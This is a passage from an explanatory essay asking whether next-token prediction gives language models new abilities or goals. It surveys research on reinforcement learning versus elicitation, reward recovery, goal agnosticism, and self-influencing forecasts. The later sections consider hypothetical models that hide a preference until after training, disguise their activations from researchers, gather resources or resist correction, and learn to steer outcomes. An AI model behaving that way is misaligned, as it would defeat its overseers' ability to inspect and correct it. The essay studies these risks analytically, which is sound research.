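Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) show in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that a model can still learn how to experiment from a fixed dataset. They built small artificial systems of five variables, A to E, in which changing one variable could affect others. An expert first changed each variable in turn to see what happened, then used the results to make a chosen variable as large as possible. The researchers trained a network only to imitate records of the expert. In all the training examples, D had no effect on E. When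 the network then acted in systems where D did affect E, it ran the experiments, discovered the connection and used it to score close to the best possible.

This does not contradict Ortega and colleagues, because the two experts know different things. The expert with the boxes already knows where the prize is, so the choice of box reveals it. The expert with the variables does not know how the variables are connected and changes all of them regardless, so those actions reveal nothing about the connections. This expert learns only from results that the model can also observe. Human writing comes from both kinds of expert. Someone logging their search for a software bug is usually learning as they go, while someone writing a textbook solution knows the answer from the start.

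Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, which had only been pretrained. In a simple text-based game, it had to experiment to find out whether colour, shape or texture mattered. After four worked examples involving two of the features, it could handle the third, but only if the examples included explanations or written reasoning. The researchers expect models that have practised acting to develop more robust strategies. The agents of 2026 routinely change a program, run it and use the result to decide what to try next, but they have had such practice, so their success doesn't come from passive learning alone.

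### LeCun's and Sutskever's doubts about scaling

LeCun made a broader objection before he left Meta in 2025, in a remark quoted by Transformer: "We are not going to get to human-level AI just by scaling LLMs." He wants to replace the prediction of individual words or pixels with a design called JEPA, which compresses what it observes into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change. This is meant to let the model ignore unpredictable details, such as the exact movement of every leaf on a tree, and focus on what matters for choosing an action. A robot using one version, Meta's V-JEPA 2, moved objects it had not seen before. LeCun's start-up, AMI Labs, hopes to develop such models for planning in general.

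JEPA also learns by prediction, so LeCun mainly disagrees about what a model should predict and what kind of experience it should have. The path puzzle somewhat supports his view, since predicting an internal state worked better there than predicting the next token. But current language models solve large versions of similar puzzles by reasoning in writing, so the weakness is not insurmountable. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, rejects more of the approach than LeCun does, because he thinks intelligence requires goals.

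Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, has more limited doubts. He claims that more computing power will not be enough without new ideas. He describes 2020 to 2025 as an age of scaling and says that "it's back to the age of research again, just with big computers". Pretraining loss fell unusually fast in 2026, but OpenAI credits long-term research as well as computing power, so the fall is not clear evidence against his claim. Sutskever has also argued that learning to predict text means learning about the processes that produced it, so he does not seem to think that prediction is confined to surface patterns.

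Some researchers also doubt that language models can learn as efficiently as people. Transformer's writer learned to drive in about 50 hours of supervised practice, while Waymo's self-driving cars have covered more than 200 million miles. The comparison is imperfect because a new driver has already spent years learning how objects and people move, and Waymo's system is not a language model. Still, a language model trained on every driving manual has had no practice at driving, and most text leaves out much of what people learn by doing. Transformer finds little hard evidence that scaling is about to stop working, so the case for the alternatives rests mainly on what their supporters expect them to achieve.

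## How much does reinforcement learning add to what pretraining provides?

OpenAI's systems became far more capable between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining loss hardly changed, so later training makes a large practical difference. Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model new abilities or only makes it do reliably what it could already do occasionally, which developers call elicitation. Marks and colleagues give programming as an example of elicitation. A base model has learned from both good and bad code, and it often writes bad code because that is a likely continuation. Training that rewards good code would draw out a skill the model already had. If all reinforcement learning worked like this, prediction would supply nearly all of a chatbot's abilities, and the reward would only select among them.

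### Reinforcement learning on checkable answers

Much of the training behind reasoning models uses problems that a program can check, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the program gives each one a reward of 1 or 0. A common version, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then makes each solution more or less likely according to a weight:

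weight = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Suppose that two of eight solutions are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct solution gets a weight of 1.73 and each incorrect one a weight of −0.58. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every weight is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem. A model that solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts will produce a correct solution in only about one group in 1,250, and a model that never solves it will learn nothing from it.

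AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, had no pretraining and started with random moves. Every game of Go has a winner, so even random play earns some rewards, but random text would almost never solve a mathematics problem. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) explains that pretraining gets around this by making sensible solutions likely from the start. But pretraining also restricts what the model tries during reinforcement learning. Most solutions the base model is very unlikely to write are nonsense and earn nothing, so the training mainly reinforces the kinds of solution it already writes.

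### Counting many attempts

To find out what a model can do at least occasionally, researchers use a measure called pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is correct. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that solves a problem 2% of the time has a pass@1 of 2% but a pass@100 of 1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 87%.

Reinforcement learning can make a model more likely to solve a problem on its first attempt but less likely to solve it at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 10% chance of solving each of ten problems on any attempt. After reinforcement learning, it solves six of them 90% of the time and the other four never. Its average chance of success on one attempt (pass@1) has risen from 10% to 54%, but its average chance of at least one success in 100 attempts (pass@100) has fallen from nearly 100% to 60%.

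Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models when they compared them before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and problems with images. The models tested on mathematics included Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion weights and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion. The trained versions did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models generally overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva mathematics problems, the largest base model was about nine percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

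In another experiment, they trained the 7-billion-weight Qwen model on 2,000 difficult mathematics problems and also tested it on 821 new ones:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
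| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the fall in pass@256 on new problems came after step 150. Over the same period, pass@1 rose by 16 points on the training problems but by only 3 on the new ones. The model may therefore have overfitted to a small set of problems, which would be a fault of this training run more than of reinforcement learning in general. The results are also less uniform than the paper's summary suggests. When Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning methods on MATH500, an easier test, all the trained models slightly beat the base model at 256 attempts, scoring 96.4 to 97.4% against 96.2%.

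On the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition with 30 problems, the base model solved 23 problems, including all 19 that the trained model solved. However, every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, and Yue and colleagues allowed up to 1,024 attempts per problem, so random guessing would find any given answer about 64% of the time. The researchers therefore removed the problems that were easy to guess and read the solutions to the hardest of the rest. Among the problems whose solutions they could judge, they found sound reasoning for five of six from the base model and four of six from the trained model.

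The programming results are more convincing, because guesswork can hardly ever pass a set of tests. Within a block of about fifty problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained one 20, including one that the starting model had missed. (The starting model was not a pure base model here, since its developer had already trained it to follow instructions.)

Yue and colleagues conclude that the reasoning ability of the trained models is bounded by that of their base models, but this goes beyond their evidence. Their runs lasted hundreds of steps, whereas Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 with reinforcement learning for many thousands. Their models also answered each problem in a single response, without the chance to run something, see the result and try again. The researchers leave open whether longer training could overtake the base model, and they suggest that interactive training might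 produce new abilities.

### Better sampling without a reward

If reinforcement learning mostly concentrates probability on solutions the base model already favours, a better way of sampling should have a similar effect without any reward. Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, propose drawing each text with a probability proportional to

P(text)^α

where P is the base model's probability and α is greater than 1. This resembles lowering the temperature, except that a low temperature sharpens the probabilities of each next token separately, whereas this rule sharpens the probabilities of whole texts.

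The two can favour different solutions. Suppose a problem has two possible opening steps, A with probability 0.4 and B with probability 0.6. A always leads to the same solution, while B leads to three different solutions with a probability of 0.2 each. With α = 2, sampling at the corresponding low temperature weights A by 0.4² and B by 0.6², so it picks B 69% of the time. The new rule weights A by 0.4² (0.16) and B by 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.2² (0.12), so it picks A 57% of the time. It therefore favours an opening that leads to one likely solution over one that leads to several less likely ones. Karan and Du think this helps with reasoning, where a plausible first step can lead to confusion.

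Nobody can apply the rule directly, because that would require adding up the probabilities of every possible text. Karan and Du use an approximation known as the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The model writes a draft, and a program picks a random position in it. The model rewrites everything from that position on, and the program decides whether to keep the new version. If the model writes by ordinary sampling, the chance of keeping it is

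min(1, (P(new draft) / P(old draft))^(α − 1))

A more probable draft always replaces the old one. With α = 4, a draft half as probable replaces it one time in eight. Sometimes accepting a less probable draft lets the program move away from a mediocre one when most small changes would make it worse. The program works through the solution in blocks and repeats the procedure many times for each block.

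Karan and Du report that their sampling method nearly matched GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, on MATH500 and beat it on the HumanEval programming test. Sampling also kept the variety that reinforcement learning tends to lose, so it did much better than GRPO over many attempts. The HumanEval comparison favours sampling, because the GRPO training did not cover programming. Also, one of the three models, Phi-3.5-mini-instruct, was not a base model.

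Later work has made the method more efficient but has not settled how well it generalises. *Power-SMC* (2026) describes a sampler for the same distribution that is 7 to 40 times faster and did at least as well on 13 of 16 combinations of model and test. *Sample Where You Struggle* (Guo, Guo and colleagues, 2026) finds that the sharpened distribution differs from the base model's mainly at a few points where the next token is very uncertain, so rewriting from random positions wastes most of the computation.

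The benefit may disappear on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) retested Karan and Du's procedure on AIME problems with Qwen3-4B-Base. On the 2025 exam, it raised accuracy from 9.6% with standard sampling to 13.8%, but always picking the most likely next token did about as well, at 13.3%. On 90 problems from the three previous years, it scored 10.0%, the same as standard sampling. The share of responses with no final answer rose from 12% to 22%, and the share that ended in repetition roughly doubled, to 13%. This could be because language models often give repeated text a high probability, so a procedure that favours probable text can favour repetition. A correctness check would not reward such repetition. Karan and Du's results show that ordinary sampling hides some of a base model's reasoning ability, but probability is not always a good substitute for checking whether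 the answer is right.

### Can later training teach something new?

Chess provides some of the clearest cases of learning after pretraining. Marks and colleagues cite experiments by Donoway and colleagues (2025) in which small pretrained models, trained further on difficult chess puzzles, seemed to acquire the skill from scratch. In *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data*, Fauber (2024) trained models with only 28 million and 125 million weights on 1,000 to 1,000,000 chess examples, and they learned to propose legal moves and solve chess problems. Fauber's models learned by imitating examples that supplied the right answers, so the result shows that later training can teach a model, but doesn't show that a reward can.

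*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* studies a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that was initially poor at chess. The researchers trained it on examples, then applied reinforcement learning to chess tasks that a program could check. Reinforcement learning substantially improved its moves, and the final model outperformed leading open-source reasoning models at chess. But measurements taken before reinforcement learning, including the quality of the model's reasoning, predicted how well it would do afterwards.

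Some skills are harder to add. Marks and colleagues also cite Guo and colleagues (2025), who found that language models had difficulty learning new encryption schemes that were uncommon in their pretraining data.

*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) presents a method meant to get past the limit that Yue and colleagues described. The method first uses many samples to find problems at or beyond the edge of a model's ability. A teacher then guides the model on those problems, and reinforcement learning consolidates what the model has learned. This raised both pass@1 and pass@256 for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek base models. The limit can therefore move, but because the teacher introduced the new patterns of reasoning, the reward may have done little more than make them reliable.

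A reward can also extend a model's abilities without a teacher. Suppose a task requires 20 correct decisions in a row, and the base model gets each one right half the time. It will complete the task about once in a million attempts, which is too rare for reinforcement learning to work. But it will complete a similar task with five decisions 3% of the time, so about a fifth of groups of eight attempts will contain a success. If training on the shorter tasks raises the chance of each correct decision to 95%, and the improvement carries over, the model will complete the long task 36% of the time. The base model could already make each decision correctly some of the time, but a developer who tried the long task on it a thousand times would almost certainly have concluded that the task was impossible for it.

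### Where elicitation and learning cannot be told apart

Whether a base model already had an ability depends on how many attempts count. Any text has some probability under a base model, so with enough samples every ability would count as already present. Yue and colleagues accept this, and reply that they used numbers of attempts that researchers could realistically run. That is a sensible limit, but a model that succeeds once in 256 attempts is of little use unless someone can recognise the correct one. This is easy for a mathematics problem with a known answer, but for a long research project it may be as hard as doing the work.

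Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) propose a different measure in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. They add up a model's losses on training examples as it first encounters them, then subtract the loss the trained model would have on the same number of new examples. The difference is the amount of useful information, in bits, that the model absorbed from the data. Suppose two models start by guessing on yes-or-no questions, with a loss of one bit per answer, and both end up almost always right. One improves after 10 questions and absorbs about 10 bits, while the other needs 600 questions and absorbs about 600 bits. The first model probably had the ability already, even though both models scored the same before training. A low bit count is not conclusive evidence of this, because a very simple rule also takes few bits to learn.

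By this reasoning, some improvements are almost certainly elicitation. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* finds that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights can achieve up to half the improvement of training all of them. At 16 bits per weight, 100 weights hold 200 bytes, which is enough to redirect a model but hardly enough to store a complex skill. Recovering 95% of the improvement took thousands to tens of thousands of weights, so more of that improvement could have been newly learned.

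Rewards also carry little information. In the training run by Yue and colleagues, each step involved 128 problems with eight solutions each, and each score of 0 or 1 carried at most one bit. Over 450 steps, that is at most about 58 kilobytes, whereas Chinchilla's pretraining text had 1.4 trillion tokens. But a system can become very capable with little outside information if it does enough computation. AlphaGo Zero became stronger than any human player using only the rules of Go and the results of its own games.

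Researchers would have to vary pretraining and reinforcement learning independently to separate their contributions. The chess experiments varied the examples used before reinforcement learning but kept the same base model. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs* kept the later training the same and varied the model. Its researchers trained versions of Qwen2.5 on as few as 29 solutions written by DeepSeek's R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-weight version recovered much of the performance of a reasoning model, while the versions with 1.5 and 7 billion weights improved slightly or got worse. Since 29 examples are too few to teach mathematics, the large model must have had most of the ability beforehand. The smaller models may have lacked it or may have had it in a form that 29 examples could not bring out.

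The share of computing power that developers use for reinforcement learning would not show how much it adds to pretraining either, because a large share can produce only a small change in the model. The model has to write out every solution before the program can score it, and it learns nothing from a group of solutions that are all right or all wrong. OpenAI gives no figures for this share when it describes reinforcement learning as elicitation, and it concedes that advances in its methods can blur the boundary between the phases of training.

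The evidence on abilities supports a limited version of the elicitation view. In small and medium-sized models, a few hundred steps of reinforcement learning on checkable answers mostly make existing skills more reliable. The much longer training of the leading systems may still add new abilities, and the experiments did not test whether post-training gives a model goals or preferences of its own.

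### Reward-trained text in the pretraining data

Comparing base models with reward-trained ones also isolates the effect of reinforcement learning less well than it appears to, because recent base models have not learned only from human writing. Marks and colleagues point out that pretraining data include information about earlier AI systems, and that this seems to influence the characters that current chatbots play. People post their conversations with chatbots online, and researchers share reasoning written by models such as R1. Pretraining data collected from the web in recent years probably contain both, along with synthetic text that developers add on purpose, and models trained with reinforcement learning wrote much of this material.

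Text from a model trained with rewards can pass on abilities as well as style. Yue and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model that DeepSeek had trained only to predict R1's written reasoning. Unlike the versions trained with rewards, it clearly beat its base model at every number of attempts tested. Whatever R1 had gained from its own rewards could thus reach the smaller model through next-token prediction.

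Pretraining data can include text generated by earlier reasoning models, so some of the reasoning ability of a 2026 base model may come from rewards used to train those models, even though its own training included none. This makes it harder to say how much prediction achieves by itself. A large base model trained only on text from before chatbots became common would be a clearer test, though it would also miss everything people have written since.

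## Does a next-token predictor have a goal?

A base model has not been trained with rewards, even if some of its training text came from models that had been. People still describe it as trying to predict the next token, and it is easy to write down a quantity that it maximises. Whether it has a goal depends on what "goal" means. The word can mean the training loss, which gradient descent lowers. It can mean an internal preference, where something inside the trained model represents a state of affairs and leads the model to bring it about. Or it can mean a fitted utility function, which an observer chooses so that the model's behaviour maximises it. Every next-token predictor has a training loss, and an observer can fit a utility function to any of them. Neither fact implies an internal preference, the kind of goal that would give a powerful system a reason to gather resources or resist correction.

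### The training loss and the model's thoughts

Scott Alexander (2026), in *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, argues that a training objective does not describe what the trained system thinks about. Evolution selected human brains for reproduction, but people solving a mathematics problem are not thinking about reproduction, and a monk can choose celibacy. Alexander thinks next-token training is closer to predictive coding than to evolution. Predictive coding is the neuroscience theory that the brain learns by constantly predicting its next sensory input. On this theory, a child learns addition partly because it helps the child predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is", yet an adult doing sums has no sense of predicting anything.

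He also gives an example from inside a language model. A line break is a token, so when Claude continues a page of text, it has to predict where each line will end. Researchers at Anthropic found that the model represents quantities, such as the number of characters so far, as positions on spiral curves in a six-dimensional space, and compares them by rotating the curves. Training produced this mechanism because it lowers the loss, but the mechanism only counts characters and compares the counts.

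Alexander is arguing against the claim that AI systems merely predict while people really think, so he writes more about thoughts than wants. By analogy with evolution, a system need not want what its training selected for. But evolution did give animals strong preferences for food and company, because those preferences helped their ancestors reproduce, and a predictor could acquire a preference in the same way if it lowered the loss. However, animals survive by changing their surroundings, which a model in pretraining cannot do, so it is much less clear how a preference about the world would help it.

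### Why a fitted utility function is cheap

Entropy-regularised reinforcement learning is a common form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for variety. The bonus is the entropy of the system's choices, which is the average negative logarithm of the probability of each choice. Let p be a language model's next-token probabilities, and let the reward for writing a token be log p(token | text so far). A system that chooses tokens with some other probabilities q then has an expected reward plus bonus of

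Σ q log p − Σ q log q

= −Σ q log(q / p) ≤ 0

The sum in the second line is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far q is from p. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p, so the best possible system is the language model itself.

Suppose again that the model continues "She poured the" with "tea" 70% of the time and "coffee" 30% of the time. The rewards are −0.36 for "tea" and −1.20 for "coffee", so the model's average reward is −0.61. Its entropy, which is added as a bonus for variety, is 0.61, so its total is zero. A system that always wrote "tea" would have an average reward of −0.36 and no entropy, for a lower total of −0.36. Without the bonus, that system would score higher than the model, so the model counts as optimal only because the observer included the bonus.

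The derivation uses no facts about language models, so it also applies to a loaded die. A die that lands on six half the time and on each other face a tenth of the time is optimal for a reward of log 0.5 for a six and log 0.1 for any other face, but this does not show that the die wants sixes. This kind of utility function only restates the behaviour. An observer cannot use it to predict what the system will do in a new situation, because they would need to know the system's probabilities there before writing down the reward.

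### Rewards recovered from language models

Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, make a stronger-sounding claim, that every model trained by next-token prediction already contains a general-purpose reward function. They start from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the behaviour of an expert who is assumed to be pursuing it well. Here the expert is the author of the training text and each token is an action. In the version they use, finding the reward that best explains the text comes down to finding the scores that make its tokens most probable. Next-token training solves the same problem, so the scores that a language model computes for each token are already a solution. Up to a scaling factor, the recovered reward is

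reward(token) = log p(token | text so far) + V(text so far) − V(text so far + token)

where V is the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the scores at that point. When we add up the rewards for a whole response, the V terms cancel except for the first, which depends only on the prompt. A response's total reward is therefore its log-probability plus a constant, which is essentially the reward in the two-line derivation.

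The recovered reward can be used to pick the better of two responses. On RM-Bench, which tests this ability, the reward Li and colleagues recovered from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 70.2%, while guessing would score about 50%. The best of four models trained specifically for such judgements scored 70.1%. The recovered reward did well on chat and safety but scored only 56.7% on mathematics and 53.2% on code. This Qwen model had also been through post-training, so some of its ability to judge responses may not have come from pretraining.

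In another experiment, they used the recovered reward for reinforcement learning on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and its average score on five mathematics tests rose from 33.0% to 38.8%. Without a bonus for variety, the response with the highest reward is always the single most probable one, so the method resembles the sharpened sampling of Karan and Du. The improvement is evidence against the view that the original model was already pursuing the reward, because a model doing so would have gained nothing from the training.

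The reward also changes with the prompt. When Li and colleagues instructed a model to judge as an academic would, its recovered reward matched 76.9% of a set of academic preferences. With instructions for literature and art, it matched 32.0% of the same set. The model can therefore judge by different standards, but this is evidence against it having a fixed preference of its own.

They acknowledge that many different rewards lead to the same behaviour, so even complete knowledge of the expert's behaviour would not reveal the true reward. Their guarantee therefore covers only comparisons between responses. It also assumes that the expert was pursuing one reward optimally, apart from the bonus for variety, whereas people who write web text have conflicting aims. They add that recovering a new reward from the improved model and training again would bring no gain, because the improved model is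 already optimal for that reward. The loaded die is also already optimal for the reward recovered from its rolls.

Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, compare next-token predictors with energy-based models, which give each complete text a single score R and make its probability proportional to exp(R). An energy-based model is also the solution to entropy-regularised reinforcement learning with R as the reward. The paper proves that every function that assigns rewards to tokens corresponds to exactly one function that assigns next-token scores, and the other way round:

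score(token) = reward(token) + V(text so far + token)

For the last token of a text, the score is the reward. For any earlier token, it also includes the value of everything that could follow. Suppose a text can begin with A, which has one possible ending with a reward of 2, or with B, which has three possible endings with a reward of 1 each. V is then 2 after A and log(3e), or about 2.10, after B, so the model begins with B 52% of the time. Its score for the first token already includes the value of the endings, so it does not have to search through them as it writes. Blondel and colleagues think this helps explain how next-token predictors can plan ahead, although the exact correspondence holds for arbitrary functions and a real transformer can only approximate it.

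The one-to-one correspondence is compatible with the finding that many rewards fit the same behaviour, because the correspondence is between rewards and scores, while the training loss depends only on probabilities. Adding 5 to every token's score at one point in a text leaves the probabilities, and therefore the loss, unchanged. But the recovered reward for the token that led to that point falls by 5, and the reward for each possible next token rises by 5. The training loss therefore gives no basis for choosing between the original rewards and the new ones.

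The probabilities do not even show whether a system was trained on rewards. Blondel and colleagues note that post-training often combines a reward, R, with a penalty for departing from the original model, and that the optimal model gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times exp(R). If the original model gives "tea" 0.7 and "coffee" 0.3, a reward of 0.85 for "coffee" and none for "tea" makes the two equally likely. Pretraining on text in which the two words were equally common would have the same effect, and neither model need have any preference about what people drink.

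### Goal agnosticism

If we can always fit a utility function to a system's behaviour, it matters what that function values. porby, a researcher who posts on the forum LessWrong, uses this idea in *FAQ: What the heck is goal agnosticism?* to describe a capable system without goals of its own. Randomly sampling a goal-agnostic system's behaviour must have a negligible chance of producing a dangerously capable optimiser that resists correction, and it must be impossible to describe the system as having unconditional preferences about the outside world. The utility function that best describes such a system assigns value only to giving the right output for each input.

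porby therefore accepts that a predictor maximises something, but what it maximises is under its complete control already. A chess player may sacrifice a queen to win the game, which is instrumental behaviour. A goal-agnostic predictor has no further goal for such steps to serve. It would have no reason to acquire money or computing power, for example, or to disguise its activations from researchers who want to inspect them.

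An imaginary machine shows why the definition needs both conditions. The machine has a switch that selects either InertBot, which does nothing, or DevilBot, which tries to bring about the worst possible outcomes. It has no unconditional preference about the world, because its behavior depends on the switch, but choosing a setting at random would be very dangerous. In a language model, the prompt is the switch. porby argues that a model trained on very varied text has so many settings that hardly any of them correspond to DevilBot.

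The variety of the training data is also porby's main reason for expecting prediction to produce such a system. Suppose a model learns to predict both chess and antichess, in which players try to lose their pieces. If a preference for keeping the queen carried over from chess to antichess, the antichess predictions would get worse, and gradient descent would weaken the preference. The same would happen with the other games, stories, programs and scientific records in the training data. A preference that applied everywhere would be wrong for most of the data, so training favours conditional behaviour, such as predicting good chess moves when the text is a game between good players.

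A similar argument applies to a desire to predict well. To act on it, a model would have to distort one prediction in order to make later ones easier. This would raise its loss on the first token, and nothing would make up for it later, because the recorded text stays the same. (Preparing internally for later tokens can pay off, as the experiments on planning found, but it doesn't change the text that the model has to predict.)

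porby acknowledges that this argument about training is not a proof, and gives about a 70% chance that some roughly goal-agnostic design can usefully provide strongly superhuman abilities. The argument concerns predictive training, and porby warns that heavy reinforcement learning with a distant reward could create unpredictable instrumental behaviour. The argument therefore applies much better to a base model than to the leading systems of 2026, which have had a lot of reinforcement learning.

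### Objections to goal agnosticism

Critics doubt that the distinction matters if a predictor can produce the same behaviour as an agent. Given the record of a game between strong players, a good enough predictor will play winning chess, and its opponent will lose whether or not the predictor has a goal. porby replies that two systems can play chess equally well but behave differently elsewhere. An extremely powerful system that only minimised its chance of losing might do terrible things to prevent a defeat, whereas a predictor would do them only if the prompt made them likely. The two systems therefore differ in their default behaviour, but this does not protect against someone who writes a dangerous prompt.

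It is also unclear where the system begins and ends. A thermostat has no preference for any particular temperature, because its behavior depends on the dial. But once someone sets the dial to 20 degrees, we could describe the thermostat and its setting together as preferring 20 degrees. A language model without a prompt is like a thermostat without a setting, and it does nothing useful until someone prompts it. porby accepts that the characters a predictor plays can have preferences that the predictor lacks. So the underlying model could be goal-agnostic while nearly every useful application of it is not.

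Goals can also give a system a reason to be careful. A system might be brilliant at designing new technology but have no wish to check what its designs would do, and so cause a disaster without wanting to. porby regards both accidental and deliberate misuse as extreme dangers, and thinks people should treat a strong goal-agnostic system as riskier than nuclear weapons.

The most difficult objection for porby is that a model could in principle predict perfectly throughout training while having a preference that would affect its behaviour only later. Its loss would be the same as if it had no such preference. porby answers that the preference would have to develop before the model was capable of hiding it, when training would suppress it. This is plausible for preferences that distort predictions, but gradient descent puts no pressure on a model to lose a preference that makes no difference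 on the training data, and no particular pressure on it to develop one. On unfamiliar inputs, porby expects inconsistent behaviour more than a single goal. Researchers could settle this only by examining models, and porby notes that small experiments might reveal a problem but could not show that future models will be free of it.

### When a forecast changes the outcome

The case for a predictor without instrumental behaviour depends on the data being fixed. If an event happens with probability f, the expected log score of a forecast p, which is the negative of its expected loss, is

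f × log p + (1 − f) × log(1 − p)

This is highest when p equals f. A forecaster that could move f towards 0 or 1 could do even better, because the event would be easier to predict. But predictions about recorded text cannot change the text.

Published forecasts can change outcomes. If depositors read that a bank will probably fail, they may withdraw their money and make the failure more likely. Suppose that publishing a forecast p makes the event happen with probability

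f(p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

If a forecaster starts with 0.9, the event will happen 74% of the time. If the forecaster then changes the forecast to 0.74, it will happen about 64% of the time. Each correction reduces the distance from 0.5 by 40%, so the forecasts converge to 0.5, the only forecast that equals the resulting probability of the event. The expected log score at 0.5 is −0.693.

A forecaster who cares only about the score can do better by publishing 0.84. The event then happens about 70% of the time, and the expected score is −0.665. A forecast of 0.16 does equally well, since the event then happens about 30% of the time. So this forecaster prefers a more predictable outcome but doesn't care whether the bank fails. It also gives up accuracy, because it publishes 84% for an event it expects to happen about 70% of the time.

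The difference lies in what each forecaster treats as fixed. The slope of the expected score is

f / p − (1 − f) / (1 − p) + 0.6 × log(p / (1 − p))

At a forecast of 0.6, the event happens 56% of the time. The first two terms compare the forecast with that frequency and sum to −0.17, which alone would push the forecast down towards 0.5. The last term, the benefit of making the outcome more predictable, is +0.24, which outweighs the others and pushes the forecast up. Ordinary training on prediction includes only the first two terms. This remains true if a developer later trains the model on text that its own forecasts have influenced, because each round of training treats the text as fixed, so the model affects the world without any incentive to steer it.

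Other training methods would include the last term. A developer might publish a model's forecasts, wait for the outcomes and use the log score as a reward for reinforcement learning. Forecasts near 0.84 or 0.16 would score higher on average, so training would make them more likely. porby describes a similar case in which the reward is the number of correct predictions over a whole episode. If the model also had to predict its own outputs, it could get more reward by writing repetitive text. Selection could have the same effect without reinforcement learning. If a company released many models and kept copying the one with the best public record, it would favour models whose forecasts made events more predictable, even if it had trained each one only on fixed data.

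Such an incentive still would not show that the model has an internal preference. The model might learn to publish 0.84 in cases like this one without representing the bank or the score as something to influence. But it would have learned behaviour that promotes a result beyond the prediction itself, and training on fixed data creates no incentive to learn that.

The extreme case is an event whose probability always equals the forecast. Every forecast is then correct, so ordinary training does not favor any of them. porby concedes that a predictor has this freedom in principle when the outcome depends on its prediction, but expects the prompt to narrow the choice. In an informal test with a self-referring prompt, GPT-4 gave five different words in eight runs, including "mirror" three times and "consistency" twice, so the prompt clearly influenced the choice but did not determine it. A model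 with a hidden preference could follow it wherever the prompt left a choice, and its loss would not reveal this.

### Are goals themselves predictions?

Some theories of the mind do not treat predicting and wanting as different things. In predictive processing, a family of theories that includes predictive coding, both beliefs and goals are models that generate expectations. Beliefs mainly predict what a person will observe, and goals mainly "predict" what the person will do. *On Goal-Models*, a LessWrong essay, builds on this idea by proposing that a goal is the same type of thing as a world model, except that it represents how an agent wants the world to be.

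The essay contrasts such goal-models with utility functions, which assign a number to every possible state of the world, usually based on a few simple features. An architect planning a cathedral knows in detail how the parts should fit together, but may be unable to say how much worse another cathedral would be, or how to trade a chance of one against a chance of the other. The architect keeps moving the work closer to the ideal, much as a guided rocket corrects its course without calculating how bad each possible miss would be. This method works less well far from the goal. A student who hopes to run a large company, for example, must first choose between very different plans, although the essay suggests that people make even these choices by trying to stay consistent with their idea of who they are.

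On this view, a network trained only to predict would already have the right kind of machinery for goals. A comment on the essay gives decision transformers as an example. These models learn to predict recorded games, and a program makes one play by fixing the result as a win and sampling the moves it predicts. No utility function is involved, but the player can be fairly good. By Bayes' rule,

P(move | win) ∝ P(move) × P(win | move)

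Suppose players in the records choose a safe move in 90% of games and win half of those, and choose a bold move in the other 10% and win 80% of those. A model predicting moves in won games will play the safe move 85% of the time, because most recorded wins followed it. An agent that wanted to win would choose the bold move. As the comment notes, these models do not reliably pick the action most likely to lead to the result, and they can also mistake correlation for causation, like the models that took their own choices as evidence.

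We can tell a goal from an expectation by what a system does when the world doesn't match it. The system should revise an expectation to fit the world, while a goal should lead it to change the world. Suppose a base model is continuing a story about a salesperson, and we add a paragraph in which the customer signs with a competitor. A predictor should now predict disappointment and write about it. If the model kept bringing the story back to a successful sale, across many stories in which that was an unlikely continuation, it would be giving up accuracy for a preferred outcome.

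Evidence from inside the network would be stronger. Researchers would need to find separate representations of the expected and preferred outcomes, and show that editing the representation of the preferred outcome changes the model's choices in many unfamiliar situations. They could also offer the system gambles between outcomes. Consistent choices in situations far from its training would be evidence for a utility function. The essay's account would fit better if the system steered well near a familiar target but chose inconsistently between gambles. The essay reports no such experiments, and its author calls the idea "fairly inchoate" and admits not knowing what a world model actually is.

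The Manhattan taxi model passes part of this test, because editing its goal compass changes where the taxi goes. By the essay's account, the model might therefore have a simple goal. But the taxi takes a less direct route than it could, so the model seems to use the compass more to predict a typical journey than to reach the destination.

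## Must advanced AI be goal-directed?

Even if today's base models have no goals, more advanced systems might need them. Many writers on AI have assumed that advanced AI must be goal-directed, meaning that it chooses actions because it expects them to bring about a future state it prefers. Their arguments appeal to the meaning of "intelligence", the losses that inconsistent preferences can cause, the demands of the hardest kinds of work, and what customers will pay for. The success of language models weakens some of these arguments much more than others.

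### Intelligence as the ability to achieve goals

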